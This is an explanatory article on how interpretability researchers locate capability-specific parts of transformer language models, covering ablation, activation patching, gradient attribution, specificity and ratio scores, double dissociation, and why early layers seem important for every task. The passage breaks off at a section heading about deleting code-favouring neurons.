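# Telling capability-specific parts of a language model from the parts all text processing needs

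## What it takes to assign a capability to part of a language model

Capability localisation is the attempt to find out which parts of a language model a particular ability depends on. The ability might be arithmetic, writing code, recalling facts or making verbs agree with their subjects, and the part might be a whole layer or a handful of weights. A reliable answer would help to explain how these models work. An engineer who knew which parts a dangerous skill depended on could also try to remove that skill and leave the rest of the model alone.

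Researchers usually damage one part of a language model and record which abilities get worse, as in studies of brain injury. But some parts are needed to process nearly all text, and damaging them destroys arithmetic along with everything else. A large drop in arithmetic scores therefore does not by itself show that the damaged part is specific to arithmetic.

### The parts of a language model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It produces longer answers one token at a time. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that define its calculations, to lower the loss. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. When the loss rises by 1 nat, the geometric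 mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens falls to about 37% of its previous value.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as a representation of the token itself. The network consists of a stack of layers, and each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP (for multilayer perceptron). Both blocks take the stream as input and add their output to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule for one layer as a plain sum:

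stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, a linear map converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

An attention block contains several attention heads working in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the earlier positions in the text and brings information from them into the current one. The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its thousands of neurons computes a single number from the stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the product to the MLP's output.

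Because these contributions are added together, an experimenter can delete or replace one and let the rest of the calculation run. Any part that can be changed separately in this way, whether a layer, a head, a neuron or a set of weights, is a component. The sum also means that a change to one component can affect every later one, which is partly why damage to early layers is so destructive. The number of components varies greatly with their size. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied models with 2 to 4 billion weights, which had 234 to 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks but 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons.

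### Three ways of measuring importance

Ablation means switching a component off and measuring what gets worse. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, set the output of an attention head to zero and take the fall in accuracy as the head's importance:

importance of a head for a task = accuracy of the intact model − accuracy without the head

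Other experimenters record the rise in loss, which registers a fall in the model's confidence even where its answers stay the same.

Zero is a somewhat arbitrary substitute for a component's output. An attention head may add nearly the same vector to the residual stream whatever the text, and later layers will have adapted to that vector during training. Deleting it disrupts those layers even though it carried little or no information about the input. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this slightly more principled, since an activation of zero has no special meaning. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes a variant that searches for the constant that does the least harm, so that any remaining harm isn't due to a poor choice of constant. Zero is easier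 to defend for single neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, observe that the activations of MLP neurons have a large spike around zero, and they treat zero as the value that carries no information.

Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output that the same component produced on a different text. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The model's activations reflect that the sentence is in English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component harms the prediction if the component matters for any of these facts. To isolate the landmark, the experimenter saves the model's activations on "The Louvre is in", then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt with one component's activations replaced by the saved ones. If the output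 moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. A component that represents only the sentence's language has much the same activations in both runs, so swapping them changes little.

Copying a component's activation from a run with an altered prompt into the run with the original prompt tests whether the component is necessary to keep the right answer. Copying the other way tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back, and the two tests can disagree. If a later component needs input from both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't repair it. If either is enough on its own, corrupting A alone breaks nothing, so A looks unimportant. Real models have this kind of redundancy, with backup heads that become active when an experimenter disables the heads that normally do a job. Heimersheim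 and Nanda cite a finding that the backup makes up about 70% of the lost effect. Removing components one at a time therefore tends to understate the importance of any component that has a substitute. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) works out a related limit for idealised networks, where patching one site at a time cannot detect certain interactions between sites. For the simplest type of connection, the undetectable share of the dimensions of the cubic functions it considers rises from 30.0% with two sites to 71.4% with five.

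Patching also takes one run of the model for every component, which is tolerable for a thousand heads and prohibitive for 300,000 neurons over many prompts. Gradient-based attribution, or attribution patching, estimates all the effects together. Let M be the score of interest, for instance the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", and let a component have activation a on one prompt and a + δ on the other. The true effect of patching is M(a + δ) − M(a). The estimate is

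estimated effect = (gradient of M with respect to a) · δ

which is the rate at which the score changes as the activation starts to move, multiplied by the distance it would have to move. One backward pass through the network yields the gradient for every component.

The estimate is good as long as the score keeps changing at its initial rate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a numerical example in which the rate changes. The quantity 1 − e^(−5x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.993 at x = 1, where its slope is only 0.034. Judged by the gradient at x = 1, the input would seem almost irrelevant, although setting x to zero would remove nearly all of the output. In language models, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two kinds of failure that make the method miss important components. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the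 error to the part of the network downstream of the component. The curvature of the whole path to the output was 2 to 66 times the component's own, and the two were hardly correlated. Their correction adds ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate, where H contains the second derivatives of M, and requires one more backward pass. Another remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two activations.

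The choice among these approximations can change the result a good deal. Li and Subramani used two gradient-based methods to find the most important heads and MLP blocks for each of six tasks. They measured overlap as the number of components in both sets divided by the number in either. The two methods' sets for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while one method's sets for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

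### Needed for the task, or needed for everything

All three methods measure whether the model needs a component for a task, but applying them to that task alone can't show whether the component is specific to it. Li and Subramani point out that a component may be critical for one task simply because it is critical for every task. A component is generic if removing it damages the processing of nearly all text, and capability-specific if removing it damages one capability much more than it damages the processing of ordinary text and performance on unrelated tasks. Bair and colleagues include this comparison in their definition of a task-specific head, whose removal must cause a substantial drop in performance on its task and have little effect on unrelated ones.

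Showing that a model needs certain parts for a task also doesn't show that those parts are enough to do it. When Bair and colleagues kept the heads they had identified for a task and switched off most of the others, the model did the task badly.

How far need and specificity can come apart is clear from the main experiment of Li and Subramani. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, working out who receives something in a sentence, copying a colour in a multiple-choice format, and easy and hard school science questions. In each of five models they identified the heads and MLP blocks that mattered for a task, set them to zero, and measured accuracy on 200 fresh prompts. For most tasks this did far more damage than zeroing a random set of the same size with the same mix of heads and blocks. Then they compared the damage with what the other tasks' components did to the same task:

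specificity gap = drop on a task from removing its own components − average drop on that task from removing another task's components

On average, removing another task's components reduced performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own components. The gap was 0.7 percentage points with one attribution method and 5.4 with the other. For sets of individual MLP neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

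The heads and blocks beat a random control but still turned out to be mostly generic. A random control only rules out the explanation that removing any equal number of components would have done the same harm. Generic components can pass this test because removing them does more harm than removing random ones on every task, including the target. Computing the attribution scores from pairs of prompts with minimal differences did not prevent the problem. The size of the unit may be partly responsible, since removing an MLP block removes everything it contributes, including whatever it does for other tasks. Replacing the components' outputs with their averages instead of zero led to the same conclusions.

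### Scores that correct for general damage

The obvious remedy is to measure importance twice, once on the task and once on a baseline, and to combine the two numbers. With a prose baseline, the second number is the same component's importance on ordinary text. The two simplest combinations are

difference score = importance on the task − importance on the baseline

ratio score = importance on the task / (importance on the baseline + ε)

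where ε is a small constant, or zero for a plain ratio. Pochinkov and Schoots use the ratio with a constant to choose which neurons to delete when they want a model to lose its coding ability. Their importance measure is the typical size of a neuron's activations, not the damage from removing it, but the formula is the same whichever measure goes into it.

Where there are several other tasks to compare with, the largest of them can serve as the baseline. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, scores attention heads in this way:

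selectivity = damage to the target task − largest damage to any other tested task

Taking the largest value is stricter than taking the average. A head that severely impaired one other task and left five intact would look fairly specific on average, but its selectivity would be low. Selectivity depends on which tasks the experimenter includes. Adding a task can lower it but never raise it, so a high score from a few tasks is weaker evidence of specificity than the same score from many.

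Accuracy brings a further complication, because tasks differ in how far a score can fall. Suppose that an ablation takes a quiz with four options per question from 85% to 55%, and an arithmetic test with free answers from 90% to 60%. Both lose 30 points. But guessing alone would earn 25% on the quiz and close to nothing on the arithmetic. The chance-corrected drop takes this into account:

chance-corrected drop = (clean − ablated) / (clean − chance)

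Here "clean" is the accuracy of the intact model. On the quiz, the model has lost half (30/60) of its accuracy above guessing, and on the arithmetic test it has lost a third (30/90). A value of 1 means accuracy has fallen to the level of guessing. The formula puts tasks with different floors on one scale, but it doesn't correct for other differences, such as long answers giving damage more chances to show.

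It also doesn't show how much harm any intervention of the same size would have done. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, therefore reports the chance-corrected drop next to a random control. One test case is a small transformer that tracks how deeply brackets are nested, with a residual stream 128 numbers wide. Deleting the 100 directions from which nesting depth was most readable gave a drop of 0.93. Deleting 100 random directions gave a drop of 0.59, which means that much of the first drop came from the number of directions deleted. Deleting only 32 directions made the comparison informative, with drops of 0.83 for the most readable directions and 0.04 for random ones.

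### An invented example with three layers

The following numbers are invented to show how the scores behave. An experimenter removes three layers of a model, one at a time, and records how much the loss rises, in nats, on maths problems and on ordinary prose.

| Layer removed | Maths | Prose | Difference | Plain ratio | Ratio with 0.05 added to the divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 − 4.0 = 2.0 | 6.0 / 4.0 = 1.5 | 6.0 / 4.05 = 1.48 |
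| 15 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 1.0 / 0.1 = 10 | 1.0 / 0.15 = 6.67 |
| 28 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.05 − 0.004 = 0.046 | 0.05 / 0.004 = 12.5 | 0.05 / 0.054 = 0.93 |

Layer 1 has by far the highest raw importance for maths. But without it, loss on prose also rises by 4.0 nats, which means that the probability of the right next word falls to less than 2% of its former value. The model can no longer process text of any kind, and its failure at maths is only one result of that.

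Layer 1 also ranks first on the difference score, with 2.0 against 0.9 for layer 15. Subtraction would remove the general damage if it raised the loss on maths and prose by the same number of nats, but there is no reason to expect that. If general damage raises the loss on maths one and a half times as much as the loss on prose, the score grows with the damage, and general damage alone explains both layer 1's 6.0-nat rise on maths and its score of 2.0.

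The plain ratio has the opposite weakness. It ranks layer 28 first, at 12.5, even though removing that layer lowers the probability of the right maths token by only about 5%, which is hardly the loss of a capability. The score is high because the ratio divides by the prose figure, which is tiny and therefore hard to measure accurately. An error of 0.002 nats in that figure could move the ratio down to 8.3 or up to 25.

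With 0.05 added to the divisor, layer 15 comes first. The constant limits how much a component's score can rise just because the component barely affects prose. Layer 15 matters considerably for maths and little for prose, so a search for capability-specific components should find it. The ranking is still imperfect, since the constant pushes layer 28 below layer 1 even though layer 1 is the generic one. Solving for the constants at which two layers tie shows that layer 15 leads for any value between about 0.001 and 0.68. Below that range layer 28 leads, and above it layer 1 does, because a very large constant makes the divisors nearly equal and the ranking returns to raw importance. The range is wide here because the three layers differ so much. Among thousands of neurons, many cases will be closer, and the constant may well decide their order.

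### Double dissociation

Even layer 15's score may only mean that maths is easier to break than prose. Neuropsychologists ran into this problem with patients who had lost one ability and kept another, a pattern they call a single dissociation. *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) explains the difficulty with running and walking. Many people can walk normally but hardly run. Running uses the same legs and lungs as walking but demands more of them, so partial damage shows up in running first. Similarly, a part of a language model that worked at half capacity might be good enough for prose but not for maths.

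A double dissociation is harder to explain away. It requires two lesions, one that harms task 1 and spares task 2, and another that does the reverse. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the textbook case, in which damage to Broca's area of the brain impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension. Running and throwing show a double dissociation, because a broken leg stops running and a broken arm stops throwing. Running and walking do not, because presumably anyone who can run can also walk.

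Suppose that two tasks draw on one shared resource, and that performance on each never improves as the resource shrinks. If lesion A harms task 1 more than lesion B does, A must have left less of the resource, so A must also harm task 2 at least as much as B does. If B instead harms task 2 more, a single shared resource can't explain the results. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves a proposition of this form for psychological measurements. Unlike difference and ratio scores, this argument compares maths with maths and prose with prose under two different lesions, so it needs no assumption about how many nats of maths loss equal one nat of prose loss.

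The invented layers show no double dissociation. Removing layer 1 harms both maths and prose the most, and removing layer 28 harms both the least, so a single resource that maths depends on more than prose does could explain all six numbers. Adding a layer 20 whose removal raises the loss by 0.2 on maths and 0.8 on prose would create a double dissociation. One shared resource could not then explain the results, because removing layer 15 harms maths more than removing layer 20 does (1.0 against 0.2), while removing layer 20 harms prose more than removing layer 15 does (0.8 against 0.1).

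Performance on each task has to be compared across lesions. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes a weaker pattern in which patient A does better on task 1 than on task 2, patient B does better on task 2 than on task 1, and A outperforms B on both. Different amounts of damage to a single resource can produce this pattern if the curves relating performance to that resource have different shapes for the two tasks. For a language model, it is therefore not enough to find one ablation that hurts maths more than prose and another that hurts prose more than maths.

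In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in six models of 24 to 123 billion weights, using 46 tasks in language and in formal, social and physical reasoning. For every task they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and used gradient-based attribution to find the 0.1% of MLP neurons that mattered most. They then replaced those neurons' activations with the values from the other problem in the pair and tested the model on all the other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the neurons came from a task in the same domain and by 2.5% when they came from a different domain. Replacing the activations of language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains. For physical-reasoning neurons,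 the corresponding drops were 16.0% and 4.1%.

These averages show the crossover that a double dissociation requires, and the models' written output agrees with them. Without the language neurons, the models made errors of grammar and word form but largely kept their reasoning, while without the physical-reasoning neurons they drew wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. Setting the neurons to zero or to their average values gave similar results. This answers much of the concern that swapping in values from a near-identical problem could hide generic damage by leaving most of a neuron's general contribution in place. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found a comparable division in five models. The overlap between the components for two tasks depended mostly on whether both were linguistic or both arithmetic, and much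 less on whether they shared a vocabulary.

Ruling out a single shared resource does not show that each task has its own module. Chater and Ganis demonstrate this with an electronic circuit of seven logic gates that performs two tasks. In one it repeats its input as the input arrives, and in the other it holds a single value and ignores later input. They damaged the circuit in 30 ways. Five lesions abolished only the repeating, nine abolished only the holding, and 16 affected both. The circuit has no separate module for either task, although anyone who saw only these counts would infer one for each. To the extent that its gates form larger groups, each group takes part in both tasks. The lesions differ in how they disturb this shared machinery.

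Simulations with trained networks give somewhat more reason to treat a double dissociation as evidence of separate parts. Bullinaria reviews studies in which researchers damaged small neural networks whose knowledge was spread over all their connections, and concludes that such networks normally yield only single dissociations. He allows one exception relevant to language, which is that uniform damage to a single network can produce a genuine double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones, because frequency protects the first group and regularity the second. Arithmetic and ordinary prose probably differ both in how often they appear in training data and in how strictly they follow rules.

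## Why the first layers look important for every task

In the invented example, removing layer 1 ruined both maths and prose, and real models behave similarly. When researchers remove the layers of a transformer one at a time, the first is usually among the most important for whatever task they measure, whether arithmetic, grammar or geography. To judge a claim that some capability depends on early layers, one needs to know how much those layers matter for ordinary text, and why.

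### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues made the most direct measurements in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024). They used four GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights and four Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion, with 12 to 48 layers each. In one experiment they deleted a layer, passing the residual stream unchanged from the layer before it to the layer after it. In the other they swapped two neighbouring layers. They repeated both experiments at every depth on a million tokens from the Pile, a large and varied text collection. At each position they compared the altered model's most probable next token, its top-1 prediction, with the intact model's. They also recorded the KL divergence, which measures how far the whole set of output probabilities has moved.

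Most layers were surprisingly dispensable, and the models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 predictions without any retraining. That range evidently describes the broad middle of the network, because deleting the first layer or swapping it with the second was catastrophic in every model. The models damaged this way spread their probability over a great many tokens, as a model would if it had almost no information about the text, rather than repeating one word. Swapping the last two layers was about as destructive in some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Scores on three benchmarks, covering everyday reasoning, easy science questions and predicting a passage's last word, varied across layers in much the same way.

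Because the text was general, these results give a baseline for each layer, and it varies widely between layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes an earlier deletion experiment with an even sharper contrast. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer raised perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) almost imperceptibly. Image-recognition networks with residual connections also depend heavily on their first layer. Smaller and larger interventions on language models fit the pattern too. Attention heads that several unrelated tasks need are in the first two layers, and removing early layers in a study of mathematics made models write incoherent text.

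### Four proposed stages

To explain the curve, Lad and colleagues propose that a transformer processes text in four stages. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into meaningful units (detokenisation). The next layers compute properties of the text, such as which sense of an ambiguous word applies (feature engineering). From about the middle of the network, groups of neurons convert these properties into candidates for the next token (prediction ensembling). The final layers then lower the probability of poor candidates (residual sharpening).

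Lad and colleagues found evidence for the later stages through other measurements on 16 models from five families. They trained simple classifiers to tell from the residual stream whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences, and accuracy peaked in the middle layers. At that depth the stream did not yet favour any particular next token. Neurons that raise the probability of specific tokens became common in the second half and were most frequent at about 85% of the model's depth, after which neurons that lower probabilities became the more common kind. Running a block of five late layers twice made the predictions more confident.

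This is still a hypothesis about averages. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different routes. The deletion results don't establish the hypothesis, since a middle layer may be dispensable because its neighbours do similar work, whatever that work is.

### Joining the pieces of a split word

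Detokenisation has the most direct support of the four. GPT-2's vocabulary has no single token for "Libertarian", so the word enters the model as "Liber" followed by "tarian", neither of which means much alone. Before the model can use what it has learned about libertarians, an attention head has to bring information about the first piece to the position of the second, since an MLP works on one position at a time. Lad and colleagues found a head in layer 2 of a Pythia model that does this. When the model reached the last piece of a word such as "shenanigans" or "circumnavigate", the head gave most weight to the first piece. It didn't do this on random sequences of the same length.

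Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found heads suited to this work in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, and they did so from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. In GPT-2 the input at position i is the sum of a vector e for the token and a vector p for the position, divided by a scaling factor σ. A head's attention score from position i to an earlier position j therefore splits into six terms:

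score = (e_i W e_jᵀ + p_i W p_jᵀ + p_i W e_jᵀ + e_i W p_jᵀ) / (σ_i σ_j) + (b e_jᵀ + b p_jᵀ) / σ_j

Here the head's weights determine W and b. The term with two token vectors measures how strongly the head links one token to another. Kamoda and colleagues set the current token to "iens" and computed this term for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7, "sap" and "Al" scored highest, and they complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the highest-scoring tokens included "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

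They then tested how well each head's scores picked out pairs of tokens that often occur together in web text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 averaged 0.88 and head 1 only 0.40. Head 1 gives its highest scores to an earlier token identical to the current one, which does not help join fragments. The position-only terms favour nearby tokens, and the pieces of a word are always adjacent. The analysis covers one layer of a small model with an older way of representing position. It also does not explain how the model avoids joining neighbouring tokens that are already whole words.

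Early layers do more than process nearby tokens, though. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether these layers use only the most recent tokens. The team ran passages from the Pile through a model twice, once in full and once cut down to the last few tokens. They subtracted the average residual stream, because all tokens share a large common component, and then compared the two runs' streams at the final position using cosine similarity. This is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

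With five tokens of context, the two streams were much more alike in early layers than in later ones, though not identical even there. Their similarity declined gradually over roughly the first ten layers. After the first layer, tokens made of letters, many of them word fragments, depended little on distant context, while punctuation and common words such as "of" and "the" depended on it more. Keeping five tokens instead of just the current one made a clear difference after a single layer, which seems to conflict with a remark by Lad and colleagues that the first layer is a function of the current token only.

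Detokenisation in early layers therefore looks real, but it probably doesn't explain why losing the first layer is so much worse than losing any other. Many common English words are single tokens and need no joining. Joining also continues beyond the first layer, as the Pythia head shows, so if lost detokenisation were the main problem, deleting the second or third layer should be nearly as harmful. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer also matters because it acts as an extension of the embedding, the step that turns tokens into vectors, and converts those vectors into the form that all later layers use.

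### The shape of importance over depth

Other methods also assign high importance to the early and late layers, though they do not all measure the same thing. In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) used layer conductance, an extension of integrated gradients that estimates how much of a word's influence on the prediction passes through each layer. They applied it to the MLP blocks of GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2 while the models processed spoken stories ten words at a time, then calculated the share of words for which each layer had the highest conductance. In all three models, this share peaked among the early layers and again among the late ones.

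The two peaks have different causes. Early layers distinguished between types of word, whereas the last layer's conductance was concentrated almost entirely on the most recent word, whatever that word was. The last layer's high score therefore mostly reflects position. Counting only the top-ranked layer for each word also exaggerates the contrast with the middle layers, because a layer that ranked a close second for every word would score zero.

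Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, asked what each layer contributes to the layers above it. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B on ten mathematical word problems, and they repeated the main measurements on other Llama and Qwen models. They skipped one layer and measured how much the contribution of every later layer changed:

relative change = size of (normal contribution − contribution after the skip) / size of normal contribution

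Skipping a layer in the first half considerably changed what the later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half changed it much less, and second-half layers, apart from the last few, also made smaller changes to the residual stream. Yet the late layers were about as important as the others for predicting the current token. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier positions and looked at later positions, skipping second-half layers had little effect, except for some layers at the very top.

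The depth profile thus depends on which output the experimenter scores. A late layer may be necessary for predicting the next token but have little effect on how the model later uses that part of the text. If a maths score counts only the final answer while the prose score averages over every token, the scores will weight late layers differently even when nothing in those layers is specific to maths. Llama's profile also comes from maths problems, so it can't serve as a prose baseline by itself.

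### Early damage spreads

The first layer is important partly because of its position. An error there enters the input of every later layer, whereas an error in the last layer affects only the output. Suppose, for illustration, that each later layer of a 32-layer model enlarges an existing error by 10%. An error made in layer 1 would grow about 19-fold by the end, while an equally large error made in layer 28 would grow only about one and a half times. The two layers would then receive very different importance scores.

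Real models also correct some errors. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) adds random noise to the residual stream at the first layer of 20 models from six families, at 10–50% of the stream's typical size, and compares their attention heads with those of the undisturbed models. The noise disrupts the early layers, but the heads generally become more alike again in later layers. If each layer in the invented model removed 5% of an error instead of adding 10%, only a fifth of the layer 1 error would be left at the end. Early damage is therefore dangerous because it can spread, but this doesn't determine how harmful a particular change will be.

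Recovery was weaker for passages that the models had memorised from their training data than for other text. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that memorisation relies on specific components. They may be right, but the noise was untargeted and still disturbed one kind of processing more than another. With a difference or ratio score, the extra disturbance would look like evidence that the first layer is partly specific to memorisation, although the experiment damaged everything that passes through that layer.

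### Later layers receive inputs they never met in training

During training, the second layer always receives the first layer's output. If an experimenter deletes the first layer, the second receives raw token and position vectors instead, and its own output then differs from what the third layer received in training. The measured damage therefore includes both the loss of the information the first layer would have added and the malfunction of later layers on unfamiliar input. Lad and colleagues give this as one reason why losing the first layer is so destructive. Deleting a middle layer disrupts later layers less, because the streams before and after it are much more alike.

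Mean ablation reduces the problem because it replaces a component's output with its average value instead of zero. However, *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found that mean ablation often failed to distinguish between groups of attention heads. Its main analysis therefore kept zero ablation and treated a large effect only as evidence that removing the heads completely harms the model's performance.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in activations from another real prompt, partly because this tends to leave the model in a less unusual state than ablation does. But even patches made of real activations can produce unrealistic combinations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all the natural states of a layer lie within a circle of radius r. Combining the first coordinate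 of one natural state, (r, 0), with the second coordinate of another, (0, r), gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the circle.

Grant and colleagues found that three common methods of intervention can produce activations unlike those in normal operation. Some of these differences are harmless because the next weights multiply the unnatural part by zero. Others activate pathways that are normally idle, and the model may then use those pathways to give the expected answer. An intervention can therefore mislead by breaking a capability that didn't depend on the component, or by seeming to confirm a mechanism that isn't there.

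Experimenters can control for the depth of attention heads by comparing the target heads with others from the same layers. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) applies this control to a copying task in GPT-2 small. Five heads chosen on one set of examples had a larger average effect on new examples than 1,000 random draws of heads and 1,000 draws matched by layer, but their specificity to the task was not robust. Layer matching removes the advantage a head gains from being early, but like any random control, it does not rule out generic heads, such as one that joins word fragments. This control is not available for whole layers, since a model has only one layer at each depth.

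### Restoring an early state restores the input

Patching a clean state into a corrupted run makes the first layers look important for a different reason. After one or two layers, the residual stream still carries the original word's identity, plus whatever those layers have added. Copying the stream at "Colosseum" into a run on "Louvre" at this depth therefore has nearly the same effect as replacing "Louvre" with "Colosseum" in the prompt, and copying it before the first layer has exactly the same effect. The right answer returns because every later layer now receives the right word, so almost any task that depends on that word will show the same recovery.

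*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) gives an example. Its experiments measure the margin by which a model favours the correct description, and swapping a name in the prompt reduces that margin. Copying the residual stream at the original name back into the swapped run restored 0.93 of the margin at layer 12 and 0.90 at layer 15, but only 0.56 at layer 16, 0.17 at layer 20 and about zero at layer 24. The high early values show only that information about the name was still at the name's position. The fall is more informative, because by layer 16 everything the decision needed from the name had reached another token, a marker. Patching that marker from layer 16 on restored the full margin.

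*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) finds the same shift in three models that had to repeat the subject of a sentence such as "the actor will see the student". Patching was effective at the subject in early layers and at the final token in late layers. Patching the last layer can also succeed trivially. In one of Jiang's experiments, copying the last layer's output at the answer's position gave exactly 100% recovery because no later layers remained. Jiang used this result only to check that the procedure worked.

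Patching that fails to restore a behavior can be equally uninformative. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies instructions that forbid a word, patching a single position in layers 0 to 17 changed the word's probability by less than 0.01. The instruction was still present at other positions, and later layers could get it from there.

It helps to copy only what one attention head or MLP block added, because this doesn't also copy the original word. Another solution is to keep the text the same and change the model. *Weight Patching* (2026) copies activations from a model specialised in some behaviour into a run of its base model on identical input, so a success can't be due to restoring the right words. The activations still only show where information takes effect during the run, which may be in a different part of the model from the weights that produce it, so the study patches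 weights as well.

### Small changes that matter a great deal

Some researchers avoid interventions altogether and judge a layer by how much it changes the residual stream. The usual score is

cosine score = average over tokens of (1 − cosine similarity of the layer's input and output)

A layer that barely changes the direction of the residual stream gets a cosine score near zero and counts as unimportant. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) compared this score with the accuracy that models lose when a layer is removed. Layer 16 of the model OLMo looked unimportant by the cosine score, but removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average over ten datasets, and to the level of guessing on one set of science questions.

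They also prove that no cosine score is low enough to guarantee that a layer can be removed safely. For any positive value, however small, there is a transformer with perfect accuracy whose lowest-scoring layer has exactly that score, and removing that layer reduces accuracy to zero. In their construction, the layer makes a slight change that later layers amplify, while the other layers score higher because they make large changes to parts of the stream that don't affect the answer. Cosine similarity can likewise miss important differences in the truncated-context test, because a later layer may depend on a small remnant of distant context.

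Across three models and ten datasets, larger cosine scores went with larger losses of accuracy, but the correlation was only 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. Hinostroza and colleagues also report that the cosine ranking gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This figure overstates how bad the ranking is, because being one place out counts as an error and even a random order of 28 layers would be wrong in about 96.4% of cases. When they count only substantial misrankings, the figure is 53.6%.

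Whether a layer looks task-specific also depends on the score used. By cosine similarity, mostly the same layers look important on every dataset. Hinostroza and colleagues instead measure the drop in accuracy, corrected for chance so that any result below guessing counts as equal to guessing. By this score, the important layers differ clearly between tasks. Removing OLMo's layer 14, which would look generic by cosine similarity, lowered accuracy by about 41% on a set of maths instructions and by about 1% on a set of coding instructions.

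### What a baseline can hide

Hinostroza and colleagues excluded the first two and last two layers when comparing rankings, on the grounds that these layers are obviously important and behave as outliers. That is reasonable for testing a score. But in a search for capability-specific components, excluding the early layers or dividing by their large effect on prose can hide work those layers do for a particular capability.

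Some parts of GPT-2's first layer may matter more for some tasks than for others. Google DeepMind's team mentions that the smallest GPT-2 has a first-layer head that detects repeated tokens, and head 1 in the analysis by Kamoda and colleagues favours exact matches. Some tasks depend on noticing a repetition, such as working out that Mary receives the milk in "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Detokenisation, which joins words that were split into several tokens, can also be specialised. Kamoda and colleagues found that the first layer can join the split names of chemical substances, among other words. A component that joined only those names would matter far more for chemistry than for most prose.

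Scoring only whole layers would miss a component of this kind. In the invented example, removing layer 1 raised the loss by 6.0 nats on maths and 4.0 on prose, a ratio of 6.0 / (4.0 + 0.05) = 1.48. If removing just one head in that layer raised the loss by 0.5 nats on maths and 0.02 on prose, the head's ratio would be 0.5 / (0.02 + 0.05) = 7.14, higher than the 6.67 for layer 15, which ranked first. The layer's ratio is still low because nearly all of the 6.0 nats come from damage that also affects prose.

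The baseline text can also make a capability-specific component look general. The Pile contains program code and scientific papers as well as ordinary prose. Disabling a component that only code needs will therefore raise the loss on this mixture, and the component's ratio score for coding will fall as the share of code in the baseline grows.

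## Scoring neurons and weights on a task against ordinary text

Pochinkov and Schoots tried to make language models forget how to code, using the Pile as their general text. About 10% of the Pile is code, so they filtered out the passages labelled as coming from GitHub. They then scored each neuron on code and on the filtered Pile, deleted the neurons that mattered relatively more for code, and measured how well the model still predicted each kind of text. A later method called MathNeuro makes a similar comparison for mathematics, but scores individual weights instead of neurons.

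### Deleting the neurons that favour code

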